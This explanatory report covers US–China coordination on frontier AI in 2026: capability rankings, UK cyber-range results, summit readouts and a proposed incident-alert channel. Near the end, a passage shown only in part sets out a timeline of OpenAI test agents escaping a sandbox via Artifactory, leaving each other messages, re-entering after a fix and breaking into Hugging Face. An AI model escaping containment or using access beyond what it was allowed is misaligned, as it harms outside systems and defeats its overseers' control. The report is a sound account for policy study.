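# International coordination on frontier AI after the US–China talks of 2026: prospects and limits

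## What is frontier AI, and who would have to coordinate?

International coordination on frontier AI is the joint effort of governments, testing bodies, scientists and companies in different countries to manage the dangers of the most capable AI models. The United States and China matter most, because their companies build those models. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In September the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the dialogue was in place and that Washington had proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The two countries are also rivals in the technology. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that American agencies accused six Chinese firms that month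 of stealing the output of American models, a charge Beijing called groundless.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and those close behind them. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry or law, and carry out long tasks on a computer, whereas older AI programs mostly did one job each. The frontier moves quickly. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI that anyone could download in April 2026, scores about the same as GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, on the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI. An agreement that set a fixed capability threshold would soon cover quite ordinary models.

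A developer is a company or laboratory that trains frontier models. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights, until the model performs well. Most American developers keep the weights private and let customers use the model over the internet, so they can block a user, add a safeguard or withdraw the model. An open-weight model has weights that its developer has published, so anyone can run or alter it and nobody can recall it. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that users can change such a model without the developer's knowledge, which makes it hard to keep the original safety controls in place.

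Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. More compute has generally produced better models, and Chinese companies have much less of it. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

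### The companies and countries at the frontier

In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, published a new version of its index, which combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. The table lists each leading developer's best score, along with the scores of the strongest Chinese models.

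| Model | Developer | Country | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | United States | Closed | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | United States | Closed | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | United States | Closed | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | Not yet released in October | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | Open | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | China | Open | 32 |

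China's distance behind the United States depends considerably on the measure used. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points on the previous version of the same index, but trails by 12 on the new one, which relies more on questions that developers cannot see in advance. Kimi K3.1 Pro still ranked first among all models on one of the nine tests, which measures work in a computer's command line. Epoch AI, which measures the gap in time, found that every model at the very front since 2023 was American and that Chinese models followed after an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Its data run to about the end of 2025. If that pattern holds, a dangerous ability that appears in an American model will probably appear in a Chinese one within about a year, quite possibly in a model that anyone can download.

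China's AI industry is also less concentrated than America's. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes three American companies competing at the frontier, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models. China has dozens of developers. Besides DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, Gul names Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, StepFun, Baichuan and MiniMax. Meituan, a food-delivery company, joined them in June 2026 with a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips, and within the month that model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Gul is writing about competitiveness, and popularity on a marketplace is a loose test of who is at the frontier. Most Chinese models are well below the leaders on the October scores, but the Meituan example shows that a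 list of the relevant companies can become outdated within months.

No company from a third country led any of the nine tests. Other countries are involved as customers, regulators, places that may be harmed, and in a few cases testers. Britain is the clearest example of a tester. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body established in 2023, has studied more than 30 frontier systems, and most of its best-known results concern American ones.

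### Risks that cross borders

Misuse is the risk that criminals or states will deliberately use a model to do harm. The main worries are cyberattacks and biological weapons. Both are on the short list of topics that MacCarthy and Schonander propose for American and Chinese experts, which also includes chemical and nuclear weapons. A pathogen spreads regardless of where it was made, and an attacker can use a model from one country to reach a network in another.

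The cyber danger became much more concrete on 1 December 2026, when AISI published the results of a test called Zero Energy. The test is a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) compares the result with one from April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. That range was a small, weakly defended network with a route deliberately included for an attacker to find. Zero Energy has stronger security and no such route. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

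OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a typical success took the model 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the quickest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

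AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI reserves that rating for models that can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

The test result does not show what a customer could do with the public version, because OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The public version's safeguards offer only limited reassurance, however, because safeguards protect only as long as the developer controls the weights. In 2025, AISI's internal tests put open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind the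 frontier in cyber skill, and the gap had narrowed by early 2026. The institute cautions that this does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps. If one does, its users will be able to remove its safeguards.

Attacks today are more ordinary. In September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had observed a large increase in attacks. By late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise", according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. It also found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster and more persistently.

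Accidents and loss of human control involve no malicious user. A model may pursue its task by means its operators never wanted, or continue when they want it to stop. During the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems during security tests. MacCarthy and Schonander also include more ordinary failures, such as defective code and mistaken recommendations, which could do catastrophic damage in a power grid or a water system. In principle, this should be the easiest area for cooperation, since no government gains from losing control of its own country's models. But a useful warning may reveal what a model can do and how badly its developer supervised it.

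Military miscalculation is the risk that one government misreads what the other's AI has done or what it is for. Suppose a model being tested at a private company escapes and enters a foreign electricity network. The foreign government sees an intrusion from a rival's territory, moving faster than human hackers usually do, and has to decide whether it is under attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that agreed contact points, emergency procedures and a common way of classifying incidents would help establish facts and intentions early in such a crisis.

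An event can move from one of these categories to another within hours, for example when the victim of an accident mistakes it for an attack. The categories are still worth separating because different people can act on each. Developers control safeguards against misuse, engineers and testers understand why a model acted outside its limits, and only governments and armed forces can reassure each other about their intentions.

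### A ladder of coordination

Proposals for coordination differ most in how much they ask of each party. Arranged by that measure they form a ladder.

| Rung | What the parties do | Example from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging information | Tell each other what they know about risks and remedies | National weather services share observations through the World Meteorological Organization |
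| Confidence-building measures | Take modest steps, such as notifications, that make misreading less likely and restrict nobody's technology | Washington and Moscow agreed in 1988 to announce launches of strategic ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead |
| Common testing standards | Test in the same way, or accept each other's results | Countries in a 1958 UN agreement recognise each other's safety approvals for vehicle parts |
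| Agreed limits | Promise not to build or do certain things | The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons and has no inspectors |
| Verified limits | Make the same kind of promise and let others check it | Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, international inspectors visit factories |

The difference between the last two is larger than it looks. The Soviet Union joined the ban on biological weapons but secretly ran a very large programme to make them. Verification would have made that harder, but it requires governments to let rivals inspect their facilities, which they are reluctant to do even for old technologies.

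Much of the debate over the American and Chinese talks is about how ambitious they should be. MacCarthy and Schonander want to limit them to exchanging information, through regular contact between technical experts who compare how they test models and reduce risks, with neither side making concessions. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they cite, wants agreements that would constrain China's development of AI and, modestly, America's own. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, takes a position in between, proposing a mechanism for managing crises and defined red lines on matters such as cyber operations and biosecurity. The argument for only exchanging information is that there is too little trust for anything more, and that failed bargaining could end the exchange too. But if each side does only what it would have done anyway, the race between them stays much the same.

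Confidence-building measures appeal to people who find both positions unsatisfactory. Sun argues that a notification system requires each side to admit that it shares a vulnerability with the other, but does not require trust. Manoj Harjani, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, thinks such a system is easily achievable but doubts that the two governments would use it effectively.

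### Who talks, and whom a deal would bind

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, who speak carefully because they can commit their governments. Track 2 talks involve only outside experts, such as academics and retired officials, who can try out ideas but cannot make commitments for their governments. Track 1.5 talks mix the two groups, with officials often attending in a private capacity. Whatever the track, the right people do not always come. At a Track 1 meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, the Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted to politics and trade.

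None of these formats necessarily includes the companies that train the models. Harjani says the private sector is missing from the 2026 plans and expects companies on both sides to keep seeking an advantage. An agreement between states binds a company only once a government has turned it into a law, a licence condition or an order. The US government has shown it can do this quickly. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic an export-control order restricting foreign access to its Claude Fable and Claude Mythos models. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable, which it had released to the public three days earlier. The government later lifted the controls on Fable.

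That order restricted who could use a finished model, which is simpler than controlling what a company trains next. Developers also hold much of the knowledge that an agreement would depend on. AISI could test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, with the safeguards off, only because OpenAI let it. Companies have also so far made some decisions that carry diplomatic weight. When Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos to strengthen their defences, it included no Chinese institutions, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a request from a Chinese think tank.

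Beijing would face a different problem because it would have to hold dozens of companies to the same terms, including some that had not yet built a model when it signed. By Gul's account, Chinese developers compete as fiercely with one another as with foreign companies, so a firm that slowed down to honour an international promise could lose its place to a domestic rival that did not. Even full compliance would apply only to future releases, since people would still have the open-weight models they had already downloaded.

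## What have the United States and China agreed?

The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, to build a channel for warnings about serious incidents, and to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. Nothing they have agreed restricts what a company may train or release, so neither government has yet had to hold its developers to an international promise. Bessent says Trump and Xi also reached a wider understanding on military AI in November 2026, but China's published account of that meeting does not include it.

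The record consists mostly of readouts, the accounts that each government publishes after a meeting. Diplomats often agree beforehand on particular sentences for both sides to publish, so a sentence that appears in both readouts is good evidence of an agreement. A sentence that appears in only one may describe an understanding that the other government would rather not publicize, or something that the government that published it hopes for.

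### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to government talks on AI at a summit in California in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese delegation. The two sides issued separate readouts and no joint text. The Americans called the discussion candid and constructive and said they had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry.

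The American delegation wanted to compare views of the risks, and had announced beforehand that it would not negotiate over US technology controls. The Chinese delegation considered those controls a large part of the subject. The Americans had also sent technical experts while the Chinese had sent diplomats, which made it even harder to find a topic that both sides could usefully discuss.

When Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited Beijing in August 2024, China said in its readout that a second round of talks would be held "at an appropriate time". It did not take place before Biden left office in January 2025. The most likely reasons are that the American election was ten weeks away when Sullivan visited, and that a departing administration could neither offer much nor guarantee that its successor would continue the talks.

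Presidents Biden and Xi agreed the only substantive text of the Biden period when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the sentence. The two presidents also endorsed developing military AI prudently and responsibly. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar nuclear commitment in 2022, so the new element was China's agreement, which came only four months after Beijing had suspended arms-control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

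The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not the systems that inform it, such as software that interprets radar data or ranks possible responses. A leader could keep formal control and still have only a few minutes to accept or reject a machine's assessment. The presidents did not define human control or set up any means of verification or follow-up talks. The commitment also required little of either country, since neither is known to have planned to let a computer launch its missiles. Even so, it gave officials on both sides a position to cite, and it is still the only statement about military AI that both governments have demonstrably published.

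### Beijing and New York, 2026

AI remained a minor item in US–China talks for most of Trump's first year back in office. When Trump met Xi in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, the Chinese readout listed AI among the areas with good prospects for cooperation, along with combating money laundering and responding to infectious disease.

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced the first real commitment. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the two presidents agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI. Xinhua, China's state news agency, was quoting Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, who was answering a question at a daily briefing several days later. Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance. He gave no date or agenda, named no official to lead the talks, and mentioned no particular danger.

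Four months passed before the officials met. In early September, two people briefed on the plans told Reuters that Bessent would lead talks in the middle of the month, the first of Trump's second term to deal only with AI. A White House official denied that any such meeting was planned. Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) is also the best available evidence of what Washington wanted, which was cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks carried out by AI. One source said the United States had proposed that developers in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. The AI passages that both governments published later that month contain nothing similar.

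The meeting took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, as part of a round of trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who oversees economic policy, led the Chinese delegation, and the American Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, sat beside Bessent. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in its headline and last sentence, and gives no detail. Four days later the Chinese Commerce Ministry's spokesman, He Yadong, gave a fuller account of the round. The trade topics he listed included tariff cuts, new boards for trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier truce. According to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, he also said that He Lifeng and Bessent had held their first dialogue on AI as the lead officials for their two sides, within the existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations.

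The New York talks are the first only if that means the first under the trade mechanism, since the two countries had already held talks in Geneva in 2024. Tariff negotiators are handling the 2026 talks, whereas diplomats and security officials handled those in 2024.

### The Washington summit

Xi arrived in Washington for a three-day state visit on 23 September and met Trump at the White House the next morning. Relations over AI had been strained. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had recently called for stricter regulation of frontier development, which he thought would need cooperation with China. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help America.

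The tone at the summit was milder. In Xinhua's readout of the talks, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (Li and Yan, 2026), Xi acknowledges that the two countries compete in AI but argues that there is more room for them to cooperate. He says they should each play to their own strengths instead of putting up defences against each other, presumably a reference to American export controls. He proposes continuing the dialogue and working together against misuse, and he wants humans to retain control of the technology. Trump, in the same readout, agrees that AI matters for humanity's future and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more, though this is Beijing's account of his views. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) has a different emphasis, with a headline in which Trump "resists curbs" while Xi urges safeguards.

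The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on Friday 25 September, as the visit ended, and China's cabinet, the State Council, published its own list of outcomes on Saturday. ChinaTechNews.com quotes the passages on AI from both documents.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Term for the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
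| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same words, with "AI" |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same words, with "AI" |

The passages match so closely that negotiators must have settled them together. Both refer to the "next" exchange, which means both governments counted New York as a session. The passages differ slightly on timing, as a meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese.

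Neither government's passage specifies who will attend the dialogue or how often it will meet, and neither gives developers a role. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. On the ladder of coordination, the dialogue is an exchange of information and the channel would be a confidence-building measure. Nothing in the September texts reaches the level of common testing standards.

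The difference in vocabulary began with Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has been replacing it with "super intelligence", a phrase that researchers normally use for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. According to Berkowitz, the White House said that the two sides had agreed to refer to AI this way, but China's own text does not do so. When a reporter asked about the American wording on 26 September, the Foreign Ministry replied that China takes the American position seriously and respects its choice of words, but did not adopt the term itself (Zhao, 2026, *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*). By November Chinese state media had settled on printing "super intelligence" when they reported Trump's remarks and "artificial intelligence" when they reported Xi's.

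The difference in names probably matters little. The American fact sheet uses SI ("super intelligence") as a new name for AI, so the two governments appear to be describing the same dialogue. The vague name could still cause trouble when officials have to write rules for the channel, because taken literally, "super intelligence" would exclude nearly every existing system.

The two governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. China's one-page statement gave few details. Neither government explained how the memorandum would relate to the incident channel, although both might seem to apply if an AI system entered a foreign power grid.

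### Did the November session take place?

It is unclear what the two countries have agreed. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. According to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, the spokeswoman, Mao Ning, advised the reporter to ask the "competent department" without naming it.

Bessent discussed the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations, a US non-profit. The Russian state agency's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (Sputnik, 2026) reported on 11 November that Bessent said the two countries had begun a new round at Trump's direction, to protect both sides from the technology's risks and prevent misunderstandings between them. He said the governments were still building the incident channel. The "new round" might be a meeting that had just started or the whole effort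 since September. Sputnik's Chinese version doesn't make clear which, as it gives no date, place or list of participants.

On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as scheduled for that month. The two lead officials, Bessent and He Lifeng, had both travelled to Shenzhen five days earlier for the meeting between Trump and Xi. They may have discussed AI there, but China's readout does not mention such a conversation, and it would be a poor substitute for the separate dialogue promised in the September texts.

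China's Commerce Ministry named He Lifeng and Bessent as leads of the talks in September, and Bessent was still speaking for the American side in November. It is less well established whether they met.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November in Shenzhen, the host city of the 2026 APEC summit. They held hands and hugged briefly, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Washington had tightened those controls three days before the meeting.

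Yang and Wang's Chinese readout for Xinhua, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), contains one sentence on AI from Xi. He called for more communication and coordination to guard against the technology's safety risks, and for AI to remain under human control at all times. The sentence comes at the end of a passage about Taiwan, trade, drugs, migration and telephone fraud. According to the readout, Trump wanted closer cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, and the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The readout contains nothing about military AI.

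Most of what is known about the American view comes from interviews. Trump gave one to Fox News from Shenzhen, and the White House release promoting it, *ICYMI* (2026), lists super intelligence among the topics. Bessent gave another to CNBC on 20 November, after returning home.

#### Humans in military decisions

Bessent counted an understanding about military AI among the trip's main achievements. He said the presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

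Those descriptions differ in scope. A rule about "any" military decision would cover a drone choosing where to fly or a missile-defence system selecting which rocket to intercept, and armed forces already automate some such decisions because people are too slow. A rule about major operations would require far less, perhaps only that a commander order an attack before machines carry it out. The word "involved" is also open to interpretation. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve every shot. China has argued at the United Nations since at least 2021 that weapons should remain under human control, also without giving a precise test of what that means.

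Bessent's account is therefore plausible, because both militaries could accept the weaker version without changing much. It also fits Xi's sentence about human control. The Chinese readout from Shenzhen has no sentence about weapons. Bessent may have given a military reading to a more general remark, or the presidents may have discussed weapons and Beijing preferred to leave that out. The evidence does not show which explanation is right. The Lima commitment covers far fewer decisions but has much firmer support, since both governments put it in writing.

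#### "Minimum guardrails"

The phrase "minimum guardrails", widely repeated after the meeting, comes from an interview that Trump gave to NBC News the same day. According to *Trump: Kunstig intelligens blev drøftet med Xi* (2026), which the Danish newspaper B.T. took from Reuters, he said that he and Xi regarded some limits on the technology, at least at a minimal level, as a good thing. Asked what a minimal level would be, Trump answered that they had not gone into definitions. Some headlines nevertheless reported an agreement, including BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

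The phrase describes an attitude that Trump said the two men shared. He did not identify any limit that either country had accepted, and the words do not appear in China's readout.

#### Trump's and Xi's positions

Trump's other remarks that week were mixed. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts his warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control. BigGo Finance reported that he opposed strong rules designed to control or suppress the technology and said he would not allow them. Yet he also told Fox News that both he and Xi favour regulation of AI, according to the Dutch agency ANP's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels* (2026), whose headline calls the rules they want moderate.

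These statements are compatible if Trump objects to heavy or international regulation but accepts light rules that each country writes for itself. That position would leave room for an incident channel and probably for expert exchanges, but very little for agreed limits on what developers may build.

Xi's public position has been steadier. At the White House and in Shenzhen, he asked for dialogue, cooperation against the risks, and human control of AI. Beijing can easily repeat these requests because they do not commit China to any particular test, threshold or inspection. When he makes them, Xi also complains about countries that put up defences against each other. His government has not published a proposal for how the two countries would verify that a model is under human control. He may still be sincere, since a ruling party that wants to control its society has its own reasons to fear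 uncontrolled software.

### Why the US Treasury runs the talks

Finance ministries do not usually handle talks about rogue software and cyberattacks. The simplest explanation is that Bessent already had a channel to Beijing. Bessent and He Lifeng had led the trade negotiations since 2025, and New York was the eighth round, so AI was added to a meeting that was going to happen anyway.

This arrangement has the clear advantage of more senior negotiators than the Geneva talks, where officials some way below cabinet rank led the delegations. Bessent is a cabinet secretary who speaks to Trump directly, and Vice-Premier He attended both the Washington and Shenzhen summits. Anything they settle therefore has a reasonable chance of surviving. For example, Bessent pressed for the incident channel in New York, and both governments announced it within a week.

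Handling AI alongside trade means that a breakdown over tariffs could also derail the AI talks. China's Commerce Ministry expected the follow-up to the New York talks to run through the trade mechanism as well. In Washington the two countries extended their trade truce by only two months, and Trump and Xi will probably decide its fate when they next meet, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Under that deadline, negotiators may also be tempted to treat a safety measure as a concession and ask for something in return.

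Bessent does not control the parts of the American government that matter most here. The Commerce Department administers chip export controls, which Beijing would most like to discuss, and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's body for testing models. Bessent had publicly disagreed with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, though he played down their differences after Shenzhen. Neither Bessent nor He Lifeng commands any military forces, so someone else would have to issue orders to carry out the understanding that Bessent described on television.

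China's side has a similar division. Its Foreign Ministry announced the dialogue in May but by October was referring questions about it elsewhere. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI services in China, has not visibly taken part in the talks, although it would probably have to enforce any rule about what Chinese developers release.

### Are the talks worth holding?

Sceptics have a strong case on results. After more than two years of meetings, the two governments have one jointly published sentence about nuclear weapons and one channel that was still being set up in November. PBS News' *WATCH LIVE* (2026) noted criticism that Xi's state visit was "heavy on pomp and light on substance", and the Associated Press found no major breakthroughs. Talks can also do harm if a friendly summit leads people to believe wrongly that someone is managing a danger.

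Former American officials who favour talking usually answer that a meeting can be useful without producing an agreement, because each side learns which risks worry the other and who in the other's bureaucracy has authority. Each may also learn how the other would interpret an accident. In the Associated Press report, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, says that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make the relationship more durable than friendship between two presidents can.

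The record partly supports this answer. Washington learned from the Geneva talks that Beijing then approached AI largely as a dispute about technology controls, as the Chinese delegation's composition and complaints showed. Beijing's choice of He Lifeng in 2026 showed that it wanted to keep the subject close to trade. This information is political, however, and engineers trying to prevent a model from escaping a test would need to know how Chinese developers contain their models and what has gone wrong. There is no public sign that the talks have produced such technical information, and they are unlikely to while trade negotiators do most of the talking. A session that included testers from both countries would be a better sign of progress than another pair of matching statements.

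Sceptics also object to the agreement's subject matter. In his Caixin column, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri welcomes the September agreement as a good first step but points out that a notification system starts to work only after something has gone wrong. He wants the governments to discuss next what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. Abiri believes that an idea that is already American policy stands in the way, and Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that it still does.

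## How would a US–China alert channel for AI incidents work?

The two governments have agreed that an incident channel should exist, but they have published almost nothing about how it would work and may not have decided much. A week after the September announcement, Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* that Bessent was still planning to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would accept one.

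Bessent described the channel most fully in a speech on 10 November. He expects it to let either country promptly and directly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). He also expects the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Nine days later in Shenzhen, Xi called for concrete action to carry out what he and Trump had agreed (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026), but the Chinese readout does not mention the channel.

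An alert has to pass through six steps before it does any good. The table lists what the governments had made public about each step by early December.

| Step | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Defining an incident | It must be "serious"; in September Bessent spoke of threats to national security | A definition, a threshold or examples |
| Noticing it | Nothing | Whether developers must tell their own government |
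| Deciding to notify | Either government may alert the other | Which office decides, and whether it may decide to say nothing |
| Writing the message | Nothing | Its contents, and who may see it |
| Answering | Alerts should be prompt | Any deadline, or any duty to reply |
| Following up | Nothing | Whether the two sides would help each other or tell the public |

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* offers a much more detailed design. Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wrote it soon after the Beijing summit in May. Neither government has adopted the proposal, but it covers most of the missing steps.

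### From the incident to the alert

Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or falls into the wrong hands, endangering life or property in a way that requires an urgent, large-scale response. This definition excludes slow problems, such as a model gradually becoming less reliable. It also excludes attacks that one government blames on the other, which they would leave to other channels.

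Bessent's phrase about threats to national security is vaguer, because each government decides for itself what its security includes. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, identifies the main unsettled question as who judges whether an incident is serious enough, and whether one side can set the threshold alone. According to Brown, Bessent told the news site Axios that the September talks had covered AI agents acting out of control and non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks. The negotiators probably have those categories in mind.

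The threshold also determines how many reports the channel carries. Huxiu cites a count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, of 1,664 cases of AI systems acting out of control by August 2026, including 306 in July. Reporting every such case would make the serious ones hard to find, but if the two governments reported only catastrophes, the channel might go unused for years and staff would forget how to use it.

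Developers will usually notice an incident before any government does, because they run the models. Bessent told Axios that US government reviews of models are voluntary, and Karson and Koh concede that neither country has a well-developed domestic system for reporting AI incidents. They favor starting to build the channel anyway, since waiting for mature reporting systems could take too long. That is reasonable, but how quickly the US government could warn China would depend on how quickly a company chose to report the incident.

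Karson and Koh propose that the State Department run the American side of the channel, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The State Department already runs the American end of a nuclear notification link with Moscow, and the Center has testing agreements with the main developers. Their Chinese counterparts would be the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration. Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political quarrels tend to disrupt military contacts first. Bessent and He Lifeng, who lead the talks, would have to hand the channel to offices like these because neither man's staff tests models.

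The message would contain technical facts and no accusations or intelligence. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests an even more modest start, which he calls "selective sharing". The two sides would begin with limited information about incidents of concern, including cases that are already public, and share more over time. This would let them practise without first negotiating exactly what each must disclose.

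The existing lines are slow. The Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice to arrange a call, according to Karson and Koh. An AI agent can do a great deal of damage in that time. A fast line would still be of limited use if the person answering did not know what to do. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack both shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). One side could therefore still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

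### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers around the world publish and download AI models. OpenAI says it was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. It had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents got out while trying to solve the test problems. Lim and Kok describe a swarm of 700 agents.

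OpenAI explained the sequence of events at a security conference in August, and Willison (2026) arranged it by date in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The agents escaped the sandbox through Artifactory, a service for storing software packages that they could reach from inside.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in an earlier training run reach the internet indirectly through Artifactory |
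| 4 July | Agents overload Artifactory and cause an outage; OpenAI cancels stolen credentials and repairs the flaw they used |
| 8 July | Agents find a new way to leave each other messages, and later break into Artifactory again |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by autonomous AI agents; OpenAI asks whether it is among those affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI discovers the second break-in to Artifactory and starts cancelling credentials |
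| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learns that the attackers had used them |

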